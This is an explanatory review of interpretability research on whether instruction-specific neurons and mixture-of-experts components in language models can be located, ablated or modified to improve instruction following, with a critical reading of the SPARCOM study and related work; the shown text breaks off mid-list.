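# Can neurons and experts tied to instructions be modified to improve instruction following?

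## Neurons, experts and what it means to follow an instruction

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then tune it on instructions so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing it. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of the trained network that do particular jobs. In May 2025, Zhang, Gao and colleagues reported in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* that small sets of components in several models respond to particular kinds of instruction, such as requests for code or for a summary. If those components enable a model to follow instructions, adjusting them might improve it with far less computation than retraining all of it. Judging that idea requires knowing what the components are, what it means to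 change one, and what counts as following an instruction.

### What a neuron contributes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer then applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Attention and the feed-forward network each take their input from the stream through a linear projection and add their results back to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model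 converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The feed-forward network in most recent open models has a gate. Shazeer proposed the common version, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use it. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{in}}\,x\big)$$

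Here $x$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step, the three $W$ are matrices of trained weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Swish is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which stays close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. The vector inside the brackets has one entry per neuron. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines a neuron's activation as exactly this entry. For a single neuron $i$ the formula comes apart into

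$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}$$

Training fixes the output vector $w_{\text{out},i}$, so the text the model is processing affects only the activation $a_i$. Each neuron can therefore push the residual stream along only one direction, and its activation sets how far. If the gate product is 2 and the input product is 3, Swish(2) is about 1.76, the activation is about 1.76 × 3 ≈ 5.3, and the layer adds 5.3 times the output vector. Doubling the activation doubles that contribution and leaves the layer's other neurons unchanged.

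A neuron with an open gate can either add or subtract its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that an input product of −3 in the same example would give an activation of −5.3, so the layer would subtract the output vector.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how one such contribution affects the next word. If the model made its prediction directly after the layer, the neuron would multiply the unnormalised probability of a token $w$ by $\exp(a_i\, e_w\cdot w_{\text{out},i})$, where $e_w$ is the vector the model uses to score that token. Doubling the activation $a_i$ squares this factor, so modest changes can have large effects. In a real model, later layers process the altered stream,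 so the final effect can be larger, smaller or different in kind.

### Layers with several experts

A dense model uses all its feed-forward weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel feed-forward networks in a layer, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small network called the router picks them. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) gives the computation for Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral AI:

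$$y=\sum_j g_j\,E_j(x), \qquad g=\mathrm{Softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(x\,W_g)\big)$$

The router multiplies $x$ by a trained matrix $W_g$, which yields one score per expert, and keeps only the $k$ highest scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each selected expert $E_j$ then computes its output, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs. Mixtral sets $k$ to 2. If the two best scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Other models apply the softmax to all the scores before picking the top $k$, and *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) presents the typical router this way.

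Each expert has its own neurons, and the router's weight multiplies their output. Changing an expert is a much coarser intervention than changing a neuron. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, and *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) reports that one expert has a hidden width of 14,336, which is also its number of neurons. Qwen1.5-MoE, the mixture-of-experts model that Zhang and colleagues examined, picks four experts per token from a pool of sixty.

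### Ways to change a component

The formulas leave room for five kinds of change.

| Change | Neuron | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | $a_i \to 0$ | remove $g_jE_j(x)$ from the sum |
| Scale | $a_i \to \alpha a_i$ | $g_j \to \alpha g_j$ |
| Set to a fixed value | $a_i \to c$ | hold $g_j$ at a chosen weight |
| Reroute | does not apply | alter the scores so that other experts run |
| Retrain | update the neuron's three weight vectors | update the expert's weights, or the router's |

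Scaling a neuron's activation and fixing it at a set value have different effects. Multiplying by a factor $\alpha$ leaves a zero activation at zero, however large $\alpha$ is, and a negative activation stays negative if $\alpha$ is positive. A fixed value switches the neuron on for every token, including those where the trained network would have left it off. If an experimenter deletes an expert's score before the router chooses, the next expert in the ranking replaces it, whereas deleting its output after the choice leaves it without a replacement. A steering vector adds a chosen direction to a layer's whole activation vector rather than changing single components.

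Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons by hand in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and fixed their activations at 3. These neurons, about 0.01% of the total, have output vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. But perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When the team used an automatic toxicity grader to choose ten neurons instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. Reducing toxicity is very different from following instructions, and GPT-2 had no instruction tuning. Still, the experiment showed that a few neurons can shift a model's behaviour, and that the effect depends heavily on which neurons are chosen.

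### Why one neuron serves several functions

A neuron tied to summarising would make a convenient handle if it did nothing else. There are good reasons to expect that it does.

One difficulty is that neurons have to share directions in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have about a hundred times as many. Their output vectors cannot all point in independent directions, so neurons with different functions end up writing along overlapping ones, which researchers call superposition. In a literature review, Gerstner and Schütze describe a further argument that the meaningful units in a model are directions corresponding to small combinations of neurons, and that each neuron can belong to many combinations. They also mention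 a middle position, in which some of these combinations consist of just one neuron. A few neurons would then each offer a way to modify a single unit, while many others would be shared among several.

Geva and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They had graduate students look at the 30 tokens that each of 280 output vectors promotes most strongly, in GPT-2 and in a second small model, and name any pattern they saw. The students found an average of 1.1 concepts per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the other model. They could match only 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55% in the second model to any concept, which left much of what these neurons do unnamed. Geva and colleagues regard their count as an underestimate.

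Scaling a neuron therefore scales everything it does, not only its contribution to summaries, on every token where the experimenter applies the factor.

### Doing the task and obeying the constraints

Zhang and colleagues describe instruction tuning as two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on many example instructions with suitable answers. In preference training, they train it to give the kind of answer people prefer.

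Instruction following has at least two parts. If a user asks a model to "Summarise this article in three bullet points and use no commas," producing a summary is task execution, which means doing the kind of work the instruction asks for. Keeping to three bullet points and leaving out commas is constraint compliance, which means meeting explicit requirements on the form or content of the answer. Papers use the term "instruction following" for either. For instance, *Inverse IFEval* (2025) defines it as giving responses that fit the intended task, while the best-known benchmark for it measures constraint compliance.

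That benchmark is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* to avoid grading by humans or by another model. It has 541 prompts and covers 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, an answer entirely in capitals, valid JSON (a data format) and a ban on commas. To make the prompts, the team added one to three of these instructions to a base request, removed illogical combinations, had a language model rephrase the rest and edited each one by hand.

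The four scores are strict and loose versions of prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the answer obeys every constraint in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. The loose versions also accept an answer that passes after the checker removes asterisks, the first line or the last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" need not cause a failure. They also accept some wrong answers, since an overlong text may meet the word limit once a line is removed. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy.

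The program checks only the constraint. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. A short answer with the wrong name would pass. A higher IFEval score is therefore no evidence that a model has become better at tasks, and a model may do its task very well but fail because it used one comma where the prompt forbade them.

The two abilities do not always improve together in practice. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of selecting a small, high-quality subset of tuning examples. Training on the selected subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data was consistently better on IFEval. The paper's explanation is that constraint compliance depends more on the data's coverage than on its quality, which seems plausible, though the comparison does not isolate coverage.

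Constraint compliance is also not a single ability. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with and without their built-in reasoning step, using the same weights. Reasoning lowered the strict prompt-level score by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of the prompts switched between pass and fail. Compliance rose by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or coordination across the whole answer. It fell by 8.5 points on constraints that depend on exact local form, largely because some answers changed in length. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same contrast then appeared in four models from another family. An intervention on neurons could likewise improve compliance with some constraints and worsen it with others without changing the average score.

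His figures also show room for improvement, since Qwen3-8B fails a quarter of the prompts without the reasoning step. That model is about the size of the smaller ones in Zhang and colleagues' study. Newer tests are harder. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports that one of them, IFBench, has 58 types of constraint. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) distinguishes another ability, following a prescribed procedure such as opening each file individually. Judging this requires a log of the model's actions, because the finished text may look the same whether or not the model followed the procedure.

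### Responding, being needed, being improvable

Three claims about a component are easy to confuse: that it responds to instructions, that the model needs it to follow them, and that changing it can make the model follow them better.

Recordings of activity can support the claim that a neuron or expert responds to an instruction, but they cannot show that this response helps the model follow it. For example, a neuron may fire on the word "summarise" and have little effect on the summary.

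To show that a component is necessary for following instructions, an experimenter has to switch it off and find that performance drops. Even then, the drop may have little to do with instructions. If a neuron helps produce grammatical sentences of any kind, removing it will spoil summaries too, so a fair test compares the damage to instruction following with the damage to other abilities.

Even if a model needs a component to follow instructions, changing that component won't necessarily raise the model's score. Its activation may already be near its best value, or the model's failures may arise elsewhere. A change can also help when the model doesn't need the component. Geva and colleagues chose ten neurons in GPT-2 for the words that their output vectors promote, and setting those neurons to a high value reduced toxic text, although they had not first shown that the model relied on them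 to avoid it.

Zhang and colleagues measured which components were active on six kinds of instruction and compared models before and after instruction tuning, but they did not alter any component and score the result. In their conclusion, they nonetheless describe "targeted modifications to sparse components" that significantly enhance instruction following, which their experiments do not test. They are more exact in the limitations section, where they leave it to future work to find effective ways to use these neurons and experts for following instructions and solving tasks.

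## Which neurons and experts respond to different kinds of instruction

Zhang and colleagues' method, SPARCOM, finds the neurons and experts that are active while a model processes an instruction. It compares them across instructions of the same kind and of different kinds, then compares each model before and after instruction tuning. The team applied it to four open base models, which have only learned to predict text, and their instruction-tuned versions. Three of the pairs are dense models (Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 13 billion, and Mistral-7B), and the fourth is the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE. All are small models from 2023 and 2024.

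### The HexaInst instructions

The team built HexaInst, a dataset of 1,200 instructions, with 200 in each of six categories: classification, code, general questions, open-ended generation, mathematics and summarisation. The language model DeepSeek R1 wrote half of each category, and the other half comes from public datasets, such as HumanEval for code and TriviaQA for general questions. Two graduate students checked the instructions for errors, redundancy, unclear wording and wrong categories, and a doctoral student settled their disagreements. The general questions include one about the first female presenter of the television programme Blue Peter, and the generation instructions include a request for a slogan for a new lipstick.

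Some details of the dataset affect how to read the results. The team wanted instructions free of other text, so some of them lack the material they refer to. One classification instruction asks the model to judge the emotion in an online marketplace comment, but no comment follows, so the model can read the instruction but can't carry it out. DeepSeek R1 wrote half of the classification instructions, and its prompt asked only for sentiment classification, so that half is narrower than the category's name suggests. The other half comes from the FLAN Collection, which also supplied half of the summarisation instructions.

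### How SPARCOM selects neurons

For each neuron $i$ and each instruction $I$, Zhang and colleagues compute an activation frequency:

$$p_i(I)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[A_i^t(I)>0\big]$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the instruction, and $A_i^t(I)$ is the neuron's value at token $t$ after the activation function. The square bracket equals 1 if that value is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron with a positive value on 9 of 12 tokens has a frequency of 0.75. The instruction-specific neurons are those whose frequency reaches a threshold $\epsilon$:

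$$S(I)=\{\,i : p_i(I)\ge\epsilon\,\}$$

In a gated network, $A$ is only part of the neuron's activation, the Swish of the gate product. It is positive exactly when the gate product is, so SPARCOM counts how often the gate product is positive and ignores both its size and the input product. A gate product of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10, so a neuron can have a frequency of 1 and still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

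A score based on size avoids this. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, rank the neurons of mixture-of-experts models by

$$\Big(\sum_t (g^t a_i^t)^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\lVert w_{\text{out},i}\rVert$$

where $g^t$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert at token $t$, $a_i^t$ is the full activation and the last factor is the length of the output vector. This measures how much the neuron actually writes into the residual stream.

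A bigger gap is that Zhang and colleagues give no value for the threshold $\epsilon$ and describe it in two ways. In the text it marks off a top percentile of the frequencies, but in the formula it is a minimum frequency. A percentile would select about as many neurons from a base model as from its tuned version, since both have the same total number. But they report that the number selected rises after tuning, so they probably used a fixed minimum.

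The choice affects how much two selections overlap by chance. The team measures overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two random sets each contain a share $r$ of all neurons, their expected Jaccard similarity is about $r/(2-r)$, which is 0.005 when each set holds 1% of the neurons and 0.33 when each holds half. An overlap of 0.4 would therefore be far above chance for the 1% sets but only slightly above it for the larger ones.

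Short instructions add noise. The Blue Peter question has roughly ten tokens. On a ten-token instruction, a neuron whose gate opens at random on half of all tokens would have a 17% chance of passing a threshold of 0.7. This noise tends to lower the overlap between any two instructions, especially short ones.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, a neuron counts as active on a token only if the router has selected its expert, so it can't be active more often than its expert is selected. The router picks four of sixty experts for each token, so an expert runs on one token in fifteen on average, and the most frequently active neurons will be in the experts selected most often. The neuron results for this model therefore partly repeat the routing results.

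### Why frequency alone can select unspecific neurons

Take three neurons and two instructions, one for code and one for mathematics, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Neuron | Frequency on code | Frequency on mathematics | Selected for | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | both | 0.69 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | code | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.02 | neither | 0.30 |

The method selects A and B for code, and only A for mathematics. One neuron is in both sets and two are in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is one half. The shared neuron, A, is open on nearly every token and would probably pass the threshold for unrelated instructions too, so it is hardly instruction-specific. Zhang and colleagues know that their selections include both general and instruction-specific neurons, and they interpret the neurons shared between categories as "general" and the others as "unique". But they apply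 the selection rule to one instruction at a time, so it cannot distinguish A from B.

The last column comes from a method that can. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to particular languages, and Zhang and colleagues cite this work as their inspiration. Tang and colleagues compute the same kind of frequency, $p_i^k$, for each language $k$. They then divide a neuron's frequencies by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy of the result:

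$$\mathrm{LAPE}_i=-\sum_k \tilde p_i^{\,k}\log \tilde p_i^{\,k},\qquad \tilde p_i^{\,k}=\frac{p_i^k}{\sum_m p_i^m}$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low if a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages and highest if the neuron is equally active in all of them. Neuron A's normalized frequencies are 0.5 and 0.5, which give the maximum entropy for two categories, about 0.69. B's are 0.89 and 0.11, and C's are 0.91 and 0.09. Selecting neurons with low LAPE therefore favors C and B over A, even though A is the most active of the three.

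Neuron C is ten times as active on code as on mathematics, but it is inactive on 80% of the code tokens. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and also require each neuron to be fairly active in at least one language. In the largest Llama-2 model, this meant a frequency above 0.515. The same filter would remove C and leave only B. A neuron like C might respond to a keyword typical of code, so whether to drop it depends on what the experimenter is looking for.

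Tang and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by frequency alone, choosing those active more than 95% of the time in a given language. Switching these off caused no clear language-specific damage, whereas switching off the LAPE neurons mainly harmed performance in the language they belonged to. This is a direct reason to doubt SPARCOM's frequency-based selection rule, although the cut-offs may differ. Tang and colleagues also estimated each frequency from 100 million tokens per language, whereas SPARCOM estimates it from a single instruction.

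### Overlap between and within categories

To compare categories, Zhang and colleagues sampled 300 instructions, 50 per category, and averaged the Jaccard similarity over all 2,500 pairs for each combination of categories. As written, the formula includes each instruction's perfect overlap with itself in the within-category average, but this adds at most 0.02.

In all four tuned models, the selected neurons overlapped more within a category than between categories. The pattern was clearest for classification, summarisation, code and mathematics. This is the study's central finding, and it seems solid as a description of the recordings, but its cause is less clear.

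General questions and open-ended generation may show the pattern less clearly because their instructions are shorter. In the tuned Qwen model, the most often selected expert numbers in these two categories were each selected about 6,000 to 6,600 times, compared with 11,500 to 13,000 times in the other four. The router makes the same number of selections for every token, so the instructions in these two categories were probably about half as long. Shorter instructions would make the frequencies noisier and the overlaps lower, even if the underlying neurons were equally consistent.

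Classification and summarisation also overlapped strongly with each other. The team suggests the two tasks draw on shared skills. But both take half of their instructions from the FLAN Collection, and the published example from each begins by telling the model what it is "given", so shared phrasing could also explain the overlap. The team says the split between AI-written and existing instructions makes it possible to separate neuron patterns from the influence of the data source. Comparing AI-written classification instructions with FLAN's summarisation instructions would be a simple way to do this, but the published averages combine the two halves.

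### Every selected expert counts

SPARCOM sets no threshold for experts and counts one as instruction-specific if the router selects it at least once while the model reads the instruction. A 20-token instruction leads to 80 selections in a layer, four per token. If the router chose at random, about 45 of the layer's 60 experts would qualify. Real routing is less even, so fewer would qualify, but the definition still excludes little.

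For each instruction, Zhang and colleagues recorded the share of tokens for which the router selected each expert in each layer, and joined these shares into one vector. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the vectors of two instructions. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of shares have a perfect increasing linear relation, and a correlation near 0 means that they have no linear relation. Correlations were clearly higher between instructions in the same category than between instructions in different categories, most of all in classification, code and mathematics.

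Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, applied a stricter definition to three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen1.5-MoE. They called an expert domain-specific only if the router chose it both often and with high certainty for one kind of text. In sentiment analysis, knowledge questions and mathematics alike, most of the activity came from experts with no marked preference, and only a minority were strongly specialised. So most of the experts that SPARCOM labels instruction-specific are probably general. One way to filter these out would be to select experts by how differently they respond to two sets of prompts.

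### Where in the network the neurons lie

In the dense models, Zhang and colleagues found many instruction-specific neurons in the early and final layers and few in the middle. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the number rose up to the intermediate layers, fell, then rose sharply at the end. The distribution looked much the same for all six categories, and tuning changed it little.

The team suggests that in the dense models, early layers encode the wording of the instruction, middle layers use a more general representation of its meaning, and late layers turn the result into output tokens. Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the language-specific neurons in the largest Llama-2 model, which have a similar distribution, with about 7,000 in the second layer, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four.

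The same shape appears for languages, which suggests that it has little to do with instructions in particular. While a model reads an instruction, its late layers are predicting the next word of the instruction at every position except the last. Many of the neurons active in those layers may therefore be helping to predict how the request continues rather than preparing an answer.

### Before and after instruction tuning

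Zhang and colleagues then gave the same instruction to a base model and to its tuned version and computed the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of neurons. These are the averages per category:

| Model | Classification | Code | General questions | Generation | Mathematics | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
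| Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For two selections of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.38 means that 55% of the neurons stayed in the selection, and 0.62 means that 77% did. For two example instructions given to Llama-2 7B, one for code and one for mathematics, the newly selected neurons were mostly in the early and late layers.

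The experts in Qwen1.5-MoE seemed far more stable. The correlation between their selection frequencies before and after tuning was 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the category. In the team's lists of the five most often selected experts for each category, 25 of the 30 entries were the same before and after tuning. The team concludes that tuning leaves the model's reliance on its experts largely unchanged and that neurons within the experts may account for more of the improvement.

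The list of busiest experts is weak support for this because it gives each expert's number in the pool of sixty but not its layer. Expert 52 in one layer and expert 52 in the next are separate networks, so the counts appear to combine experts that share only a number. In the tuned model, number 52 is among the top five in all six categories, but that is little evidence about any particular expert.

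The difference between 0.5 for neurons and 0.92 for experts is also partly due to the measures used, Jaccard similarity for neurons and Pearson correlation for experts. Suppose three neurons have frequencies of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.10 before tuning and 0.69, 0.72 and 0.10 afterwards. A threshold of 0.7 selects only the first neuron before tuning and only the second afterwards, so the Jaccard similarity is 0. The Pearson correlation between the same frequencies is 0.996. Small shifts across a threshold can therefore change the selected set completely while barely affecting the correlation.

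Zhou and colleagues compared neurons and experts more fairly, using rank correlations for both. They followed two families of open mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE and Instella, through training. The median correlation between the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning was 0.97 for neurons and 0.99 for experts in OLMoE, and 0.85 and 0.91 in Instella. Neurons changed more than experts, as Zhang and colleagues concluded, but the difference was much smaller than Zhang's figures suggest. The later stages of tuning, including preference training, barely changed either ranking.

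### Vocabulary, topic or task

Zhang and colleagues argue that the neurons they identified respond to the core of an instruction with little influence from its wording, since instructions within a category vary in vocabulary and syntax. They did not test this. Instructions for code tend to mention lists, arrays and programming languages, and those for mathematics contain numbers, so neurons that respond to such words would produce the same overlaps. The team concedes that shared vocabulary leads to some overlap between categories, but it could also explain the overlap within them.

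*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what LAPE-selected neurons respond to. The team rewrote text from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order. LAPE then selected largely different neurons, with a Jaccard similarity to the original set typically below 0.3. The selected neurons changed much less when the team shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the words. Neurons that looked specific to a language were mostly tied to its written form. Equivalent tests for HexaInst would completely reword an instruction, or scramble it until it is no longer an instruction, and check whether the same neurons pass the threshold.

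Other evidence suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues selected the top-ranked 6.25% of neurons for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code in six mixture-of-experts models, including the tuned Qwen1.5-MoE. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% for random sets. Most of the difference remained when they compared only token types that occur in every domain. The overlap within a domain was also 22 to 40 percentage points higher than the choice of experts alone would produce.

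They also found that different forms of task activated different neurons. Within the same domain or language, the neurons for multiple-choice questions and free-text tasks overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 67% and 61% for two samples of the same form. This is closer to a difference between instructions than the domain results are, but multiple-choice questions also look different on the page, so surface form may again play a part.

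The strongest evidence that experts respond to more than vocabulary comes from *RA-MoE* (2026), which compared the experts tied to particular tasks in a DeepSeek-V2 model. The sets of experts for the same school mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.458. The sets for mathematics problems and general knowledge questions, both in English, had a similarity of only 0.054. The mathematics problems share digits and symbols across languages, but most of their words differ.

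In contrast, the Mixtral team found that the model's routing follows syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) likewise found that most experts receive tokens from different sources, such as GitHub or scientific papers, roughly in proportion to how common those sources are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in OLMoE's late layers as narrow specialists that perform particular syntactic or functional operations on text about any subject. If so, an expert that is active during summarisation instructions may be handling a grammatical construction common in them.

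These findings are compatible if routing depends on several things. Some neurons and experts probably respond to a text's topic or the requested task, not only to its individual words. SPARCOM cannot identify which of the components it selects do this.

### Activity while reading and success in answering

SPARCOM's frequencies are averages over the tokens of the instruction, so they don't cover activity while the model generates its answer. Processing the instruction does affect the answer through attention, but a neuron that helps to keep a summary short, for example, might not activate until the model starts generating the summary. An experimenter who wants to improve answers would also need to know about activity during generation.

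Zhang and colleagues also did not grade any answers, so they did not compare instructions that a model followed well with ones that it followed badly. The base models have not been tuned to follow instructions, yet they share more than half of the selected neurons with their tuned versions, in a similar distribution over the layers. Much of the activity must therefore come from processing the text of an instruction, which a model does whether or not it follows it. The neurons that are selected only after tuning may be better candidates, but tuning changes much more than instruction following.

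The six categories are all kinds of task, and none isolates a constraint such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The study therefore leaves open whether the selected neurons help a model comply with constraints, even if all of them turn out to help it carry out tasks.

The abstract nonetheless claims to demonstrate the "critical role" of these components in carrying out instructions. The conclusion refers to "targeted modifications", but the only modification in the study is the instruction tuning that the models' developers had already done, and they did not aim it at these neurons. No later version of the paper with interventions appears to exist. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their code and data on acceptance, but the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists neither a dataset nor a model. Anyone who wants to modify these neurons would first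 have to choose a threshold and select them again.

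## What switching components off shows

Ablation tests whether a model depends on the neurons and experts that SPARCOM finds active. An experimenter switches a component off, runs the model again and measures what it can no longer do.

### Ways to switch a component off

The simplest way to switch off a neuron is to set its activation to zero, which removes its whole contribution to the residual stream. This can remove too much. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 4 on ordinary text and rises to 6 when the model has to summarise. Later layers have adapted to its usual contribution, so setting the activation to zero disturbs them on every kind of text. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average on ordinary text, 4, which removes only the extra 2 that comes with summaries. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies mean ablation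 to attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, replacing their outputs with their average on natural text.

Another option is to set the neuron to a low percentile of its usual activations. In a gated network this value can be negative, which does more than switch the neuron off.

### What a fall in performance proves

A large fall shows that the model needs the component for something, but not necessarily for the ability under test. An older experiment by Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, is a good example. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual instruction-tuned model, the same questions in ten languages. For each question, they sorted the neurons by whether they were active on the last token in all the languages, in some, in one or in none. Then they set one group at a time to zero. The model had to judge whether a statement was true,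 false or inconclusive given another statement:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8% | 41.8% |
| Active in all languages | 9.85% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Active in some | 10.30% | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| Active in one | 3.12% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| Random | 15% | 53.1% | 41.8% |

The neurons shared by all languages matter most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ablating them cut accuracy in English from 59.1% to 3.0%. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so a score this low suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving any of them. The ablation probably broke its ability to produce a usable answer at all, rather than its reasoning in particular.

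The comparison between groups is also uneven because the shared neurons are, by definition, active in every test. A neuron active in only one language is already inactive in the other nine, so setting it to zero changes little when the test is in one of those languages.

Switching off random neurons can also do harm. On a second task, which asked about facts supplied in an English text, switching off a random 5% of neurons left BLOOMZ's accuracy in English almost unchanged but cut its accuracy in Russian from 30.6% to 0.8%. Without this control, an experimenter could easily have attributed a similar drop to the specific neurons they had selected.

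Researchers can also check whether components are specific to one task by ablating them and testing the model on other tasks. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for most components, ablation did fairly little harm to other tasks. But ablating the components for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, in the worst cases to between 62% and 73%.

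If switching off a single component doesn't lower performance, that is weak evidence that the component plays no part, because others may be compensating. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it, which helps a model continue a pattern. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off one induction head had little effect on recognising patterns, but switching off more than three effectively disabled the ability. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), switching off the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability, depending on the model.

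### Heads and neurons needed for constraint compliance

The most relevant ablations so far are in *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments mainly used three pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and six IFEval constraints, including avoiding commas and answering entirely in capitals.

To find candidate components, the team first averaged the difference between the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction in the prompt. This gave one direction for each constraint. They then copied a single component from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

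$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ copied})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})}$$

$F$ measures how closely the residual stream matches the direction. The published score is the fraction of the gap that a component closes, averaged over many prompts. The team calculated one score by copying only the component's activation and another by copying its weights. Copying activations mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly picked out neurons in the early layers.

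The detailed results are for the all-capitals constraint. Ablating a few of the selected heads sharply reduced compliance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little compliance. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads pass on a signal that other components create. If so, ablating the heads would block the signal, and restoring them would help little in a base model that doesn't create it.

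Ablating a relatively small set of early-layer neurons made compliance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the effect. An experimenter who tested such neurons one at a time could therefore miss them all. Restoring the set recovered much more compliance than restoring the heads did. In the later layers, the effects of individual neurons added up more gradually.

Two choices limit how far these results generalise. The team studied these six constraints because the directions their method found for the other IFEval constraints were too weak to use, so the six may be the constraints with the clearest mechanisms. The team also mostly screened neurons with a fast approximation, because testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. The approximation's top 1,000 neurons matched 80% of the exact method's choices in the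 smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

### One mechanism or many

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models probably use "a shared computational mechanism" to process instructions, because instruction-specific neurons are distributed similarly across layers for all six kinds of instruction. The inference is weak, because two kinds of instruction could each have 1,000 specific neurons in the second layer and share none of them.

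Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a shared mechanism more directly and concluded that there isn't one. They studied three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and nine tasks:

- character count, word count and JSON format
- including a given word and excluding one
- topic, sentiment, formality and toxicity

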